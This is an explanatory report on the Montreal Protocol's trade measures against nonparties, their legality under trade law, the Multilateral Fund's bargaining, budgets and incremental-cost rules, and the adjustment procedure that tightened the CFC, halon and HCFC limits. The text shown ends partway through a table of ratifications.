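South Korean factories made 36 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances the country consumed in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990. The OECD thought the country could probably have become self-sufficient. If the share had kept rising by 16 percentage points a year, domestic production would have covered all consumption in 1993, the year the parties' export ban began. This is only a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that losing foreign CFCs would not have hurt South Korea for long.

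Joining also looked expensive, because the first estimates of South Korea's adaptation costs were much higher than the amount it could expect from the Multilateral Fund. But South Korea exported electronics worth $13.5 billion in 1989, the industry was still growing, and its main markets were the United States and Europe, whose governments were bound by Article 4. The OECD calls South Korea perhaps the most important example of a country that joined because of the trade measures.

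The parties never carried out the threat to these exports. Annex D covered refrigerators and air conditioners but not televisions or circuit boards. Only a ban on products made with CFCs could have kept most Korean electronics out, and the parties decided against one in 1993, the year after South Korea joined.

In 1992, nobody in Seoul could have been sure that the threatened trade restrictions would prove unenforceable. Staying out of the Protocol would have meant risking a large export industry on the findings of a technical panel. If South Korea joined because it feared for these exports, a trade threat can work before anyone knows whether customs officers could enforce it. Countries still outside after 1993 had less to fear from these restrictions.

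The OECD lists several other reasons why South Korea might have joined. Public concern about the ozone layer had risen sharply. Membership offered technical help, the ten-year grace period and perhaps some money. The countries that sold CFCs to South Korea had reason to press it to join, since they would otherwise lose the right to deduct those exports. Multinational companies had also made clear that they were moving to new technologies.

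The grace period and money from the Multilateral Fund are not very convincing as South Korea's main reasons for joining the Protocol. The country remained a party even while it lacked Article 5 status and therefore had no grace period. When it regained the status in 1994, it accepted the parties' request that countries in its position not draw on the Fund. The government may still have expected to benefit from both when it decided to join.

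The plans of the multinational companies are harder to dismiss. If foreign customers no longer wanted components cleaned with CFCs, Korean firms would have had to change their methods whether or not their government joined the Protocol. That would have made binding limits less costly to accept, but it does not explain why the government accepted them.

Joining the protocol also restricted Korean exporters. Gallagher reports that in 1989 the parties had barred developing countries from using the extra supplies meant for their "basic domestic needs" to expand production of CFC-containing goods for export.

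South Korea joined after the London meeting, which had both created the Fund and extended the export ban to all parties, so the timing does not show why it joined. The OECD's account relies on earlier published studies and quotes no Korean official. The trade figures show only that ministers had good reason to worry about electronics exports. Records of the government's discussions might show whether they did.

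South Korea's case makes it plausible that a trade threat can get a country that depends on exports to the parties to join, even when joining is costly and the funding offered falls short. It provides little evidence about countries with large home markets. The OECD found that the trade measures were not enough for some of those countries, which could have become self-sufficient in CFCs, and that financial aid was crucial in getting them to join.

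### Wider membership or less leakage

The negotiators later disagreed about the main purpose of Article 4. Some said it was to bring in as many countries as possible. Others said it was to stop the CFC industry from moving to nonparties, and that wider membership was a side effect.

The text supports both views. The export ban hurts countries that have no CFC factories and no plans to build any. The ban reduces their CFC use, but it also looks like pressure to join. But paragraph 8 of the article allows the parties to exempt a nonparty that meets the treaty's limits. If the parties had wanted membership for its own sake, they would have had no reason to exempt a country that refused to sign.

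The OECD reports very few documented cases of CFC producers or users moving to nonparties to escape the limits. It credits the efforts to widen membership, and the trade measures were only one of these. The small number of cases is weak evidence of Article 4's effect, because companies had fewer places to go as more countries joined, and less reason to move as substitutes became cheaper.

By 1997 the Protocol had 163 parties. The 24 states still outside it had about 120 million people in total, and none was a significant producer or consumer of the chemicals it controlled. The OECD describes an "accelerator" effect in the trade measures, because each country that joined left the remaining nonparties with fewer places to buy CFCs and to sell goods that depended on them. By the same reasoning, the measures would have had little force if the first members had been small markets. But the United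 States and the European Community were among the first signatories in 1987, so outsiders stood to lose important customers from the start.

### The exemption for countries that comply

To qualify for the exemption in paragraph 8, a nonparty must submit data, and a meeting of the parties must find that it fully complies with the limits and with Article 4. The nonparty must therefore refuse to trade in the chemicals with other nonparties. In 1987 the exemption applied only to the parties' imports from such a country. When the parties banned exports to nonparties, they extended the exemption to exports.

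The test in paragraph 8 refers to the limits in Article 2, which developed countries must meet, and does not mention the grace period for developing countries in Article 5. Read literally, it required a developing country that stayed out of the protocol to meet those limits at once, although one that joined had until 1999 to freeze its CFC consumption. Paragraph 8 would not have helped South Korea, whose consumption was still growing.

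Colombia did pass the test in November 1992, when the other governments found it in full compliance before it had become a party. Under UNEP's *Decision IV/17B*, Colombia's exemption began on 1 January 1993, the day the export ban took effect, and lasted until the Protocol entered into force for the country.

At the same meeting, the parties offered temporary relief to other nonparties. Under UNEP's *Decision IV/17C*, a state that reported full compliance by 31 March 1993, with supporting data, could keep receiving the chemicals from parties until the next annual meeting. At that next meeting, the parties asked the Secretariat to tell these states that the trade restrictions applied to all nonparties. UNEP's *Decision V/3* records that Malta, Jordan, Poland and Turkey asked for more time to finish ratifying the London Amendment.

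Nine decisions appear in UNEP's *Trade with non-parties in compliance with the Protocol*, the latest from 2012. Some of them set general rules. Four concern particular countries, twelve in all:

| Year | Countries |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Colombia |
| 2005 | Belgium, Poland and Portugal |
| 2005 | Tajikistan |
| 2012 | Bahrain, Bolivia, Chad, Ecuador, Haiti, Kenya and Nicaragua |

Colombia was the only one of the twelve outside the Protocol altogether. The others were parties that had not yet ratified the Beijing Amendment of 1999. Governments had written the exemption for countries outside the Protocol, but they used it more often for parties that were slow to ratify amendments.

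### When a member counts as a nonparty

Members needed an exemption because of paragraph 9, which the parties added in London. It treats a state as a nonparty for any chemical whose limits the state has not accepted. The OECD reports that in 1997 only 116 of the 163 parties had ratified the London Amendment and only 72 the Copenhagen Amendment, so 47 members were nonparties for carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. Without paragraph 9, a government could have avoided the limits on a newly controlled chemical by not ratifying the amendment, and still bought the chemical from countries that had ratified it.

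The rule was hard to apply to HCFCs because the Copenhagen Amendment limited their consumption and the Beijing Amendment limited their production. According to a paper published by UNEP for the parties' 2003 meeting, this was the first time two amendments had set limits on the same substance. The Beijing Amendment also banned HCFC trade with nonparties from January 2004, but it was unclear whether a country that had ratified only the Copenhagen Amendment counted as a nonparty. If so, that country was about to lose its HCFC trade with every party to the Beijing Amendment.

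The parties settled on a single interpretation in UNEP's *Decision XV/3*. A developed country needed both amendments. Developing countries would not count as nonparties until 2016, when their own HCFC limits were due to begin. A developed country that had not ratified in time could keep trading until the end of the parties' 2005 meeting if, by 31 March 2004, it did three things:

1. told the Secretariat that it intended to ratify the Beijing Amendment as soon as possible
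2. certified that it was complying with the earlier limits and with Article 4
3. sent data to support this

Eight countries did so, according to UNEP's *Comments by the Implementation Committee on information received by the Secretariat* (2004): Australia, Greece, Italy, Kazakhstan, Poland, Portugal, Russia and Ukraine. Nine did not: Austria, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Belgium, Ireland, Latvia, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan.

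Formally, Belgium could no longer trade HCFCs with Germany or France. But the European Community had ratified the Beijing Amendment on 25 March 2004, and the Implementation Committee, the body of ten parties that reviews compliance, was not sure whether this ratification covered member states that had not ratified the amendment themselves. The committee left the question to the next meeting of the parties and suggested that the nine countries could apply for an exemption under paragraph 8. The following year the parties took decisions on Belgium and Tajikistan, and on Poland and Portugal, whose temporary relief was running out.

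In 2007 the parties brought forward the developing countries' HCFC freeze to 2013. A year later, in UNEP's *Decision XX/9*, they moved the date from which these countries could count as nonparties for HCFCs to 1 January 2013. That new date explains why the parties adopted UNEP's *Decision XXIV/2*, on Bahrain, Kenya and five others, in November 2012. All seven were developing countries that had not ratified the Beijing Amendment, and the trade ban was due to apply to them within weeks.

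The parties were more willing to threaten fellow members with the loss of trade than to impose it. In 1997 they had also rejected a proposal to ban trade in controlled substances with parties that failed to introduce import and export licences. By 2014, however, every party had ratified the first four amendments. The trade ban may have led some of them to ratify sooner, since it set a deadline for what parliaments could otherwise have put off as a formality.

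### Is the ban legal under trade law?

On their face, the Protocol's trade bans conflict with two rules in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which is now part of the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Article I requires a WTO member to give the same product the same treatment whichever member it comes from. Suppose two WTO members export methyl chloroform, and only the first has ratified the London Amendment. Under the Protocol, a third country that has ratified the amendment may import the chemical from the first but not from the second. GATT's Article XI prohibits most bans on imports and exports.

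GATT's Article XX makes an exception for trade restrictions necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health. It makes another for restrictions that conserve an exhaustible natural resource, if the government also limits domestic production or consumption. The OECD suggests that the ozone layer could qualify on both grounds, and the Protocol's parties do limit their own production.

A nonparty could have argued that the ban was not "necessary". Earlier trade panels had asked whether the government had another measure reasonably available that conflicted less with the trade rules, and the nonparty could have said that financial aid alone would have persuaded countries to join. The parties could have replied that aid would not stop a country with no interest in joining from selling CFCs.

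Article XX also prohibits arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail. The parties' best defence on this point is paragraph 8 of the Protocol's Article 4, which lets a nonparty that meets the limits keep trading. The OECD notes that any discrimination therefore depends on what a country does about the chemicals, not on treaty membership as such. The parties showed that they were prepared to apply paragraph 8 when they exempted Colombia.

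This defence is weaker where the nonparty is a developing country. If two developing countries had the same income and CFC use, only the one in the treaty would get ten extra years to meet the limits. The nonparty must also convince a meeting in which it has no vote. The parties could answer that any country was free to join and claim the grace period, but that would concede that the discrimination depends on membership.

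A ban on products made with CFCs would probably have been the hardest to defend. It would have treated identical circuit boards differently because of how factories had cleaned them, and whether trade rules allowed such a distinction was disputed. The parties decided against the ban in 1993, so they did not have to settle the question.

Two parties to the Protocol could take a dispute through the Vienna Convention's procedures, which begin with negotiation and mediation, or go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice if both agreed. In 1996 the WTO's environment committee said that members in such a dispute should consider trying the treaty's own procedures. A country that had never joined the ozone treaties could not have used these procedures and would have had to go to the WTO.

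No country had brought such a case by 1997, according to the OECD, which thought governments would be reluctant to challenge a treaty that so many others had signed. A later overview, the WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*, explains the rules on nonparties without mentioning any dispute. It adds that these rules mattered less once every state had ratified the Protocol in 2009, because the original bans no longer applied to anyone. They became relevant again with the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which some parties have yet to ratify.

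## India, China and the Multilateral Fund

Trade bans put little pressure on a country that could make its own CFCs and sell the products at home. China and India both had CFC factories and together had nearly 40 per cent of the world's people. A consultancy study cited by Gallagher projected that, without limits, India's use of ozone-depleting substances would double between 1990 and 1996 and reach four and a half times its 1990 level by 2010. According to the OECD, both governments made clear that they would join the Protocol only if they received enough financial help. The bargaining that followed led to the Multilateral Fund.

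### The bargaining before London

Developing countries had more than three-quarters of the world's population but accounted for less than 16 per cent of world consumption of ozone-depleting substances. In March 1989 Chinese delegates at a conference in London criticised the Protocol as unfair.

The main aid donors did not want a new fund. At the parties' first meeting, in Helsinki in 1989, the United States, Britain, Japan and West Germany argued that existing aid programmes and institutions could handle the money. The British called a global fund a "rather simplistic idea". The United States at first opposed any special funding arrangement. Gallagher attributes this to fear of setting a precedent that developing countries might invoke for environmental problems that would cost far more to solve.

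Most governments had accepted the principle of a fund by the spring of 1990, but they still disagreed about almost every detail. In May, a month before the London meeting, American negotiators rejected the idea that the money should be additional to existing aid. They said the World Bank could provide it from its current resources.

Nobody knew how much money developing countries would need. One study put the cost to India alone at $1 billion between 1990 and 2010. Another estimated that a fund for all developing countries would need $240 million to $300 million in its first three years. The head of UNEP estimated $2 billion to $10 billion or more over ten to eighteen years. Donors asked for further studies before committing themselves, which many developing countries saw as a delaying tactic.

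Countries disagreed just as much over who would control the money. Donors wanted the World Bank to have a large role, but voting power there depends largely on financial contributions, and many developing countries wanted UNEP to run the fund alone. India also wanted help for countries that had not yet joined the Protocol.

India's most difficult demand was for technology on terms that would let developing countries make CFC substitutes themselves, instead of buying them at a higher price from the companies that had sold them CFCs. Governments in developed countries replied that private firms owned much of this technology and would do less research if they had to give the results away. Gallagher reports that the dispute threatened to hold up the whole London negotiation.

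### What the parties agreed

In London the parties adopted a new Article 10, which is printed in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990). It set up a financial mechanism, including the Multilateral Fund, that "shall meet all agreed incremental costs" of Article 5 parties in complying with the limits. Contributions had to be additional to other aid, a requirement the United States had argued against.

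The Americans got some protection against the funding arrangement becoming a precedent. Article 10 ends with a statement that the arrangement does not prejudge what governments might do about other environmental issues. A new passage in the preamble describes the sum needed as predictable and says the money can be expected to make a substantial difference to a scientifically established problem. Gallagher reads this passage as an attempt to set conditions for funding that global warming would arguably fail to meet.

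India got less than it wanted on technology. Article 10A requires parties to take "every practicable step" to transfer the best available substitutes to Article 5 parties under "fair and most favourable conditions". According to the OECD, developing countries had asked for preferential and non-commercial terms. The agreed wording gives them no right to a licence if a company refuses to sell one.

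The parties set the budget for 1991–93 at $160 million, with up to $80 million more if other large countries joined. The negotiators had China and India in mind, though the terms did not name them. Because the London Amendment could not take effect before 1992, the parties set up an interim fund by a separate decision. Its governing committee first met in September 1990, and the parties made the Fund permanent at the end of 1992.

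### If the money falls short

Developing countries also wanted protection in case donors did not pay. Paragraph 5 of the revised Article 5 states that their capacity to comply, and their actual compliance, "will depend upon" the financial help and technology promised in Articles 10 and 10A. Paragraphs 6 and 7 turn this into a procedure:

1. An Article 5 party that has taken "all practicable steps" but cannot meet a limit because of inadequate help notifies the Secretariat in writing.
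2. The Secretariat tells the other parties, and nobody may use the non-compliance procedure against the notifying party in the meantime.
3. The next meeting of the parties decides what to do. It can extend the protection.

This is weaker than an escape clause because the party's limits stay in force and its protection from the non-compliance procedure ends at the next meeting unless the parties renew it. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed ones. Developing countries therefore cannot excuse one another without support from most donors.

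According to Gallagher, India took paragraph 6 to mean that it could keep making CFCs if it did not receive the technology. The text contains no such exemption, although paragraph 5 would have made it awkward for donors to condemn a country they had failed to help.

DeSombre's account of the Fund's first decade does not mention any country using the procedure. Countries had little reason to use it before July 1999, when the first CFC limits for Article 5 parties began. Malaysia warned that year that it might delay its phase-out, as part of a campaign by developing countries for a larger budget. A government could apply such pressure without proving that it had taken all practicable steps.

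### Did the money bring them in?

China joined on 14 June 1991, less than a year after the London meeting, and its accession added $40 million to the Fund. India and Brazil followed in 1992. The OECD reports that membership rose rapidly after the parties agreed on the Fund, and it calls the money critical for India and China. It argues that once those two had joined, the trade bans made membership attractive to practically all other countries. DeSombre goes further, describing the Fund as the element that allowed universal participation.

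The case that the Fund brought countries into the Protocol is strongest for China and India. Before the London meeting, both governments had stated the financial terms on which they would join, and both joined within two years of getting a version of those terms. Neither depended on imported CFCs, so the export ban alone does not easily explain their decisions. They might still have joined for less money, because a government that hopes to be paid has good reason to say it will not join for free.

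The sums were also small compared with the expected costs. After China joined, $40 million of the extra money remained for India's accession, or about $13 million a year. The study of India's costs implied an average of $50 million a year over two decades, though India did not need most of that immediately because its limits were still years away. The open-ended promise to meet agreed costs was probably worth more to both countries than the first budget, and they also gained a share of control over the Fund's spending.

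The general rise in membership after 1990 is weaker evidence of the Fund's effect, because the London meeting also widened the ban on exports to nonparties. The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the effects of the different incentives, though economists have since tried to model how funding and trade bans work together.

### Who pays and who decides

Parties without Article 5 status pay for the Fund. They divide the cost according to the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget, which is based mainly on national income. Some governments and environmental groups had wanted to charge countries by their use of the chemicals instead, so that the polluter would pay. A donor can give up to 20 per cent of its share as direct aid to a developing country, if the aid is additional and goes towards the same kinds of cost that the Fund covers.

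The OECD says that Article 5 countries with high consumption also contribute to the Multilateral Fund. The treaty only encourages Article 5 parties to contribute, but it requires contributions from developing countries whose consumption is too high for Article 5 status.

An Executive Committee of fourteen members, seven from each group, runs the Fund, and its chair alternates between the groups. The committee tries to decide by consensus, but the OECD and DeSombre give different rules for what happens if it has to vote. The OECD says a decision needs two-thirds of each group, or five of its seven members. DeSombre says it needs two-thirds of all the votes and a simple majority of each group. If everyone votes, that means ten votes, with at least four from each group. DeSombre's version is probably right, because it matches the rule in Article 10 for the parties' own decisions about the Fund.

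Under either rule, spending the money requires the agreement of both donors and developing countries. Formal votes are very rare in the ozone treaties. According to the Ozone Secretariat's draft record, delegates heard in July 2026 that a vote to choose between two countries competing for one seat on a different committee would mark the first failure to reach consensus in the Protocol's history.

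### What counts as an incremental cost

An incremental cost is the extra cost of using or making a substitute instead of the controlled substance. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs $600,000 of new equipment to stop using CFCs. If the factory would have spent $200,000 in the same period replacing worn-out CFC equipment anyway, the incremental cost is $400,000. The Fund pays that amount, as a grant or a cheap loan, and the factory pays the rest.

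The word "agreed" in Article 10 matters because a company has an incentive to understate what it would have spent anyway. The parties adopted a list of the types of cost that qualify, and the Executive Committee can add to it. Governments had drafted most of this list by early 1990 with little argument, disagreeing mainly about costs to products' final users and about more expensive imports.

Gallagher objects to the parties' rule that the Fund would help a country that imported substitute chemicals in bulk, but not one that imported finished CFC-free refrigerators at a higher price. Many developing countries imported most of their cooling equipment, so this rule favoured countries with their own factories. A study for UNEP had argued that the price increases would usually be too small to justify compensation.

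### From national programme to payment

Four agencies carry out the work: UNEP, the World Bank, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). A project normally goes through these stages:

1. The government and one of the agencies survey where the country gets its ozone-depleting substances and how it uses them. They then write a national programme for reducing that use.
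2. An agency prepares a project, such as the conversion of a foam factory, with its costs and the tonnes it will remove.
3. The Fund's secretariat reviews the proposal and can send it back for changes.
4. A subcommittee examines the project, and the Executive Committee approves or rejects it.
5. The agency pays out the money as the work proceeds, with the consent of the country's government.

DeSombre notes that many people regard the secretariat's review as the most important check. The Executive Committee can also refuse approval, and at its third meeting it rejected all the agencies' work programmes because they were confusing and overlapped. The decision shocked the agencies.

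The figures that the agencies gave the parties in 1997, which the OECD reproduces, show roughly what the Fund paid for each kilogram:

| Agency | Value of projects | Use to be ended | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank | $250 million | 50,000 ODP tonnes | $5.00 |
| UNDP | $158 million | 20,130 ODP tonnes a year | $7.85 |
| UNIDO | $111 million | 15,356 tonnes, not weighted by ODP | $7.23 |

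UNIDO's total covered nearly 260 projects in 58 countries. An average project therefore worked out like this:

- Cost: $111 million ÷ 260 = about $427,000
- Amount removed: 15,356 tonnes ÷ 260 = about 59 tonnes
- Cost per kilogram: $427,000 ÷ 59,000 kg = about $7.20

The Fund pays once for a reduction in CFC use that recurs every year. If a factory would have gone on using CFCs for another ten years, a single payment of $7.20 per kilogram of annual use comes to 72 cents per kilogram avoided. By comparison, the American tax on CFCs in 1995 was nearly $12 per kilogram sold. But if the factory was about to switch anyway, each kilogram avoided cost the Fund much more than 72 cents.

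### Slow payments and new factories

The most common early complaint was that the money arrived slowly. By the end of June 1997, UNDP had paid out $62 million of its $158 million. DeSombre reports that by early 1999 the Executive Committee had approved nearly 3,000 projects, but that countries had achieved only about a third of the reductions expected from them. Some delay was unavoidable because the agencies had never run a programme like this and factories take time to convert. The secretariat's checks also slowed approvals, but without them the Fund would have paid for more bad projects.

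A harder problem was that the promise of money could change how governments and companies behaved. DeSombre calls this a moral hazard, because a country that can get others to pay may put off something it would otherwise have done at its own expense. It could also build new CFC plants, profit from them for a few years and then ask the Fund to pay for their closure.

In 1996 China applied for money to convert a halon plant while building others to increase its halon output. The rules at the time allowed this, but the Executive Committee ended this practice by requiring countries to show that their total consumption of a substance would fall before they could get money to close or convert a plant. The committee had also decided that the Fund would not pay for plants built after August 1995.

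These rules removed the reward for building new plants, but they did not screen out older ones that would have closed even without help. The incremental-cost rule was meant to exclude spending a company would have made anyway, but reviewers in Montreal could not know its plans. The ozone layer still benefited if the payment brought the switch forward by a few years.

Some of the money went back to the donors' own industries, because projects often bought equipment, chemicals and expertise from companies in developed countries. DeSombre thinks this made those companies more willing to support the treaty. Gallagher warned that the Fund should not become a subsidy for them, and pointed out that a factory applying for help might belong to a multinational.

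She also worried that the Fund would pay for conversions to HCFCs, leaving developing countries dependent on chemicals that the rest of the world was about to abandon. The parties later had to phase out HCFCs in developing countries too, and the Fund is still paying for that phase-out.

### Paying countries that threaten to stay out

Critics could also say that the London agreement rewarded China and India for holding out. Countries that had joined early, such as Mexico, received nothing extra for doing so, while the budget rose by half when China and India joined. Other governments could conclude that they would gain more by delaying.

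The Multilateral Fund did set the precedent that the United States had feared. DeSombre finds that every major global environmental agreement negotiated since then has included aid for developing countries' incremental costs. The 1992 biodiversity convention links aid to obligations even more directly, stating that how far developing countries carry out their obligations will depend on the money and technology they receive.

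Bargaining continued after countries joined, because the parties have to agree on the Fund's new budget every three years. DeSombre feared that, as production shifted to developing countries in the 1990s, those countries might demand higher and higher payments to stop producing.

The donors' best reply is that if China and India had stayed out, their growing use of CFCs could have cancelled much of what developed countries had achieved at home, at a far higher cost than $80 million. Donors could also argue that paying was fair, since developed countries had caused most of the damage. Even if both arguments are right, the two countries might have accepted less than $80 million.

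### The budget from 1991 to 2029

The parties replenish the Multilateral Fund for three years at a time. Before each period, they ask the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel to estimate how much money the fund will need, and then they negotiate the total.

| Period | Budget |
|---|---|
| 1991–93 | $160 million, plus $80 million for China and India |
| 1994–96 | $510 million |
| 1997–99 | $540 million |
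| 2024–26 | $965 million |

Donors did not pay all of this on time. The first three budgets totaled $1.29 billion. Equal yearly payments would have come to $1.11 billion by the end of 1998, but DeSombre reports contributions of $847 million by early 1999. Late payment may not explain the whole gap, because a new budget can include money left over from the previous one.

In 2023 the parties agreed to replenish the Fund with $965 million. IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges* describes this as the largest replenishment the Fund had received. It is four times the first budget in cash terms, though part of the increase is due to inflation. Now that CFCs have been phased out, most of the money goes towards replacing HCFCs and HFCs, many of them in equipment that would once have used CFCs.

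In May 2026 the panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–29. Governments were still negotiating the amount at the parties' meeting in Kigali in early November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*, which also reports concern that pressure on national budgets would make a large package hard to agree on. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, recommended a sum comparable to the previous $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). That is more than $250 million below the panel's lowest estimate.

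Money had also become a worry for the treaty's own institutions. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) lists an item on "ensuring the viability of Montreal Protocol operations" at the parties' meeting that month. The Fund was still approving projects. In July 2026 its Executive Committee agreed to spend $111 million on work in 93 countries, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026).

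The panel expects the requirement to be $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion for 2030–32 and then to fall to $600 million to $700 million for 2033–35.

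## From a 50 per cent cut to a phase-out: the adjustment procedure

At the London meeting that created the Multilateral Fund, the parties also replaced the 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. Two years later, in Copenhagen, they moved the date to 1996. No government had to ratify either change. Under Article 2(9) of the Protocol, a meeting of the parties can tighten the limits on listed chemicals for every member, including any that vote against the change.

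### How an adjustment works

The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) prints the original and amended rules together. The procedure has six steps:

1. **Assessment.** Panels of experts review the science, the environmental effects, the available technology and its cost. Article 6 requires the parties to reassess the limits at least every four years.
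2. **Proposal.** The Secretariat sends any proposed change to the parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. **Consensus.** The parties must make "every effort" to agree without a vote.
4. **Vote.** If that fails, two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt the change "as a last resort". They must also meet a second condition, which the parties changed in 1990.
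5. **Notification.** The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records, sends the decision to all parties.
6. **Binding force.** The change binds every party six months later, unless the decision sets a different date.

An adjustment can change only the ozone-depleting potentials in the annexes and the size and timing of the limits on chemicals already listed there.

Under a separate rule in the 1987 text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the 50 per cent cut would go ahead unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. Deepening the cut was easier than cancelling it, because that required parties representing only half of total consumption.

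### Who could block a change

The second condition in the 1987 text was that the parties in favour account for at least half of all the parties' consumption. The United States, Japan and the European Community together had at least two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, so together they could veto any adjustment.

UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) replaced this condition with separate majorities among Article 5 parties and among all other parties. The list of delegations in UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) gives an idea of the effect, naming 53 countries that were already parties, about 21 of them developing countries.

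- **Developing countries.** Under the old rule, they needed 18 votes to deny a proposal its two-thirds majority. Under the new rule, 11 of the 21 could block it.
- **The largest users.** The United States, Japan and the Community's twelve members had 14 votes. That was just short of half the developed countries present, so they could no longer block a proposal on their own.

The new rule also benefited developed countries, which kept a veto as a group however little they consumed. They were about to give up CFCs and halons, so their share of consumption would fall with every cut they made. Under the old rule, a few large developing countries, above all China, would have held a veto by the late 1990s.

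The new rule took effect in August 1992, but strictly only for parties that had ratified the London Amendment. By the end of July 1993, 65 had done so. Nobody had to work out which rule applied when only some parties had ratified, because the parties did not vote. They adopted the London and Copenhagen adjustments by consensus, and the OECD wrote in 1997 that majority voting existed only in theory.

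### CFCs and halons from 1987 to 1992

The 1990 and 1992 limits below come from UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London at the Second Meeting* (1990) and UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen at the Fourth Meeting* (1992). They show how much developed countries could consume, as a percentage of their 1986 level:

| Year | CFCs, 1987 text | CFCs, London | CFCs, Copenhagen | Halons, 1987 text | Halons, London | Halons, Copenhagen |
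|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1993 | 80 from July | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 1998 | 50 from July | 15 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Secondary accounts of the halon limits differ from these texts. DeSombre reports that the parties agreed in Copenhagen to cut halons to 25 per cent of their 1989 level by 1994 and end them by 1996. Those limits apply instead to the ten further CFCs listed in 1990. She and the OECD also date the original halon freeze to 1993, a year later than the texts do.

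The London adjustment loosened the CFC limits before tightening them. It dropped the 20 per cent cut due in July 1993, and the next cut did not apply until January 1995. Over those eighteen months, developed countries' total CFC allowance was higher than under the 1987 text by 30 per cent of one year's baseline. The stricter limit for 1995 offset the increase within a year.

The limits for 1993 to 1999 can be added up to show the total CFC consumption each version allowed, measured in years of consumption at the 1986 rate:

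- 1987 text: 0.5 + (5 × 0.8) + (1.5 × 0.5) = 5.25 years
- London: 2 + (2 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.15) = 3.45 years
- Copenhagen: 1 + (2 × 0.25) = 1.5 years

The 1987 text would also have gone on allowing half a year's worth in every year after that.

Many governments had wanted to go faster in London. Thirteen of them, including West Germany, Canada and Australia, declared they would end their own use of CFCs by 1997. The European Commission said it had accepted the agreed schedule reluctantly. Article 2(11) lets any party go further than the treaty requires, so the thirteen could act on their declaration, but the common schedule could be tightened only as fast as the more cautious governments would accept. The London text did commit the parties to review the CFC schedule in 1992 with the aim of speeding it up.

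When they met for that review, they had worse news about the ozone layer but better news about substitutes. According to UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* (1992), Robert Watson, who chaired the assessment panels, said that ozone depletion was much more serious than in 1990. Even if every country followed the London schedule, chlorine in the atmosphere would rise from about 3.5 parts per billion to more than 4 by around 2000. But industry was about three years ahead of that schedule, and the panels thought countries could end CFCs between 1995 and 1997 and halon production by 1995 or earlier. Down To Earth's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* (1992) says the alarming ozone data helped push delegates towards earlier dates.

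The parties set phase-out dates of 1996 for CFCs and 1994 for halons. They could exempt uses they agreed were essential, which made it easier to accept early dates before every user had found a substitute. The exemption could have become a large loophole, but DeSombre reports that the parties set up a process for judging applications and rejected a number of them.

### HCFCs

HCFCs do much less damage to ozone than CFCs, and industry adopted them as replacements. The Copenhagen Amendment of 1992 was the first to limit their consumption. Because countries giving up CFCs would need more HCFCs for a time, each developed country's cap was its HCFC consumption in 1989 plus 3.1 per cent of its CFC consumption that year. A country that had used 2,000 ODP tonnes of HCFCs and 100,000 of CFCs would have a cap of 5,100 tonnes.

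The Global Atmosphere Division's *Summary of Revisions to the Montreal Protocol* (1993) lists the cuts that were to follow the 1996 freeze: to 65 per cent of the cap in 2004, 35 per cent in 2010, 10 per cent in 2015 and 0.5 per cent in 2020. The final phase-out was due in 2030.

The parties then tightened these limits by adjustment. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records that in 1995 they reduced the CFC share in the formula to 2.8 per cent, which would lower the cap in the example to 4,800 tonnes. They also reserved the last 0.5 per cent for servicing existing cooling equipment. In 2007 they lowered developed countries' 2010 limit from 35 to 25 per cent and applied the same cuts to production, which they had previously only frozen. Most of the 2007 acceleration applied to developing countries, which accepted an earlier freeze and a series of cuts before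 their final phase-out.

### Amendments bind only those that ratify

The parties cannot use an adjustment to add a chemical to the treaty, which is why HFCs later needed an amendment. The 1987 text was less clear. It referred to the Vienna Convention's amendment procedure, which involves ratification, but also said that a decision to add a chemical would take effect once two-thirds of the parties voting had accepted it. The London Amendment deleted that sentence.

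The Protocol now has three ways of changing obligations:

| Change | Procedure | Which parties it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter limits on a listed chemical | Adjustment | All that have accepted controls on the chemical |
| A list of products that parties may not import from nonparties | Annex | All that do not object |
| New chemicals or articles | Amendment | Only those that ratify |

DeSombre notes that environmental treaties usually either let a commission make rules that states can opt out of or require states to ratify each change, but the adjustment procedure does neither.

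The parties adopted the London adjustments and the London Amendment on the same day, 29 June 1990. According to the British government's official text, the adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, a little over eight months later. The amendment took more than two years, until August 1992, even though the parties had lowered the number of ratifications it needed from two-thirds of all parties to twenty. At the Copenhagen meeting, the acting president complained that late ratifications had delayed it. The Copenhagen adjustments took effect ten months after they were adopted.

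Even after an amendment took effect, many parties had still not ratified it:

| Instrument | Ratifications in 1997 | Ratifications in September 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 163 | 170 |
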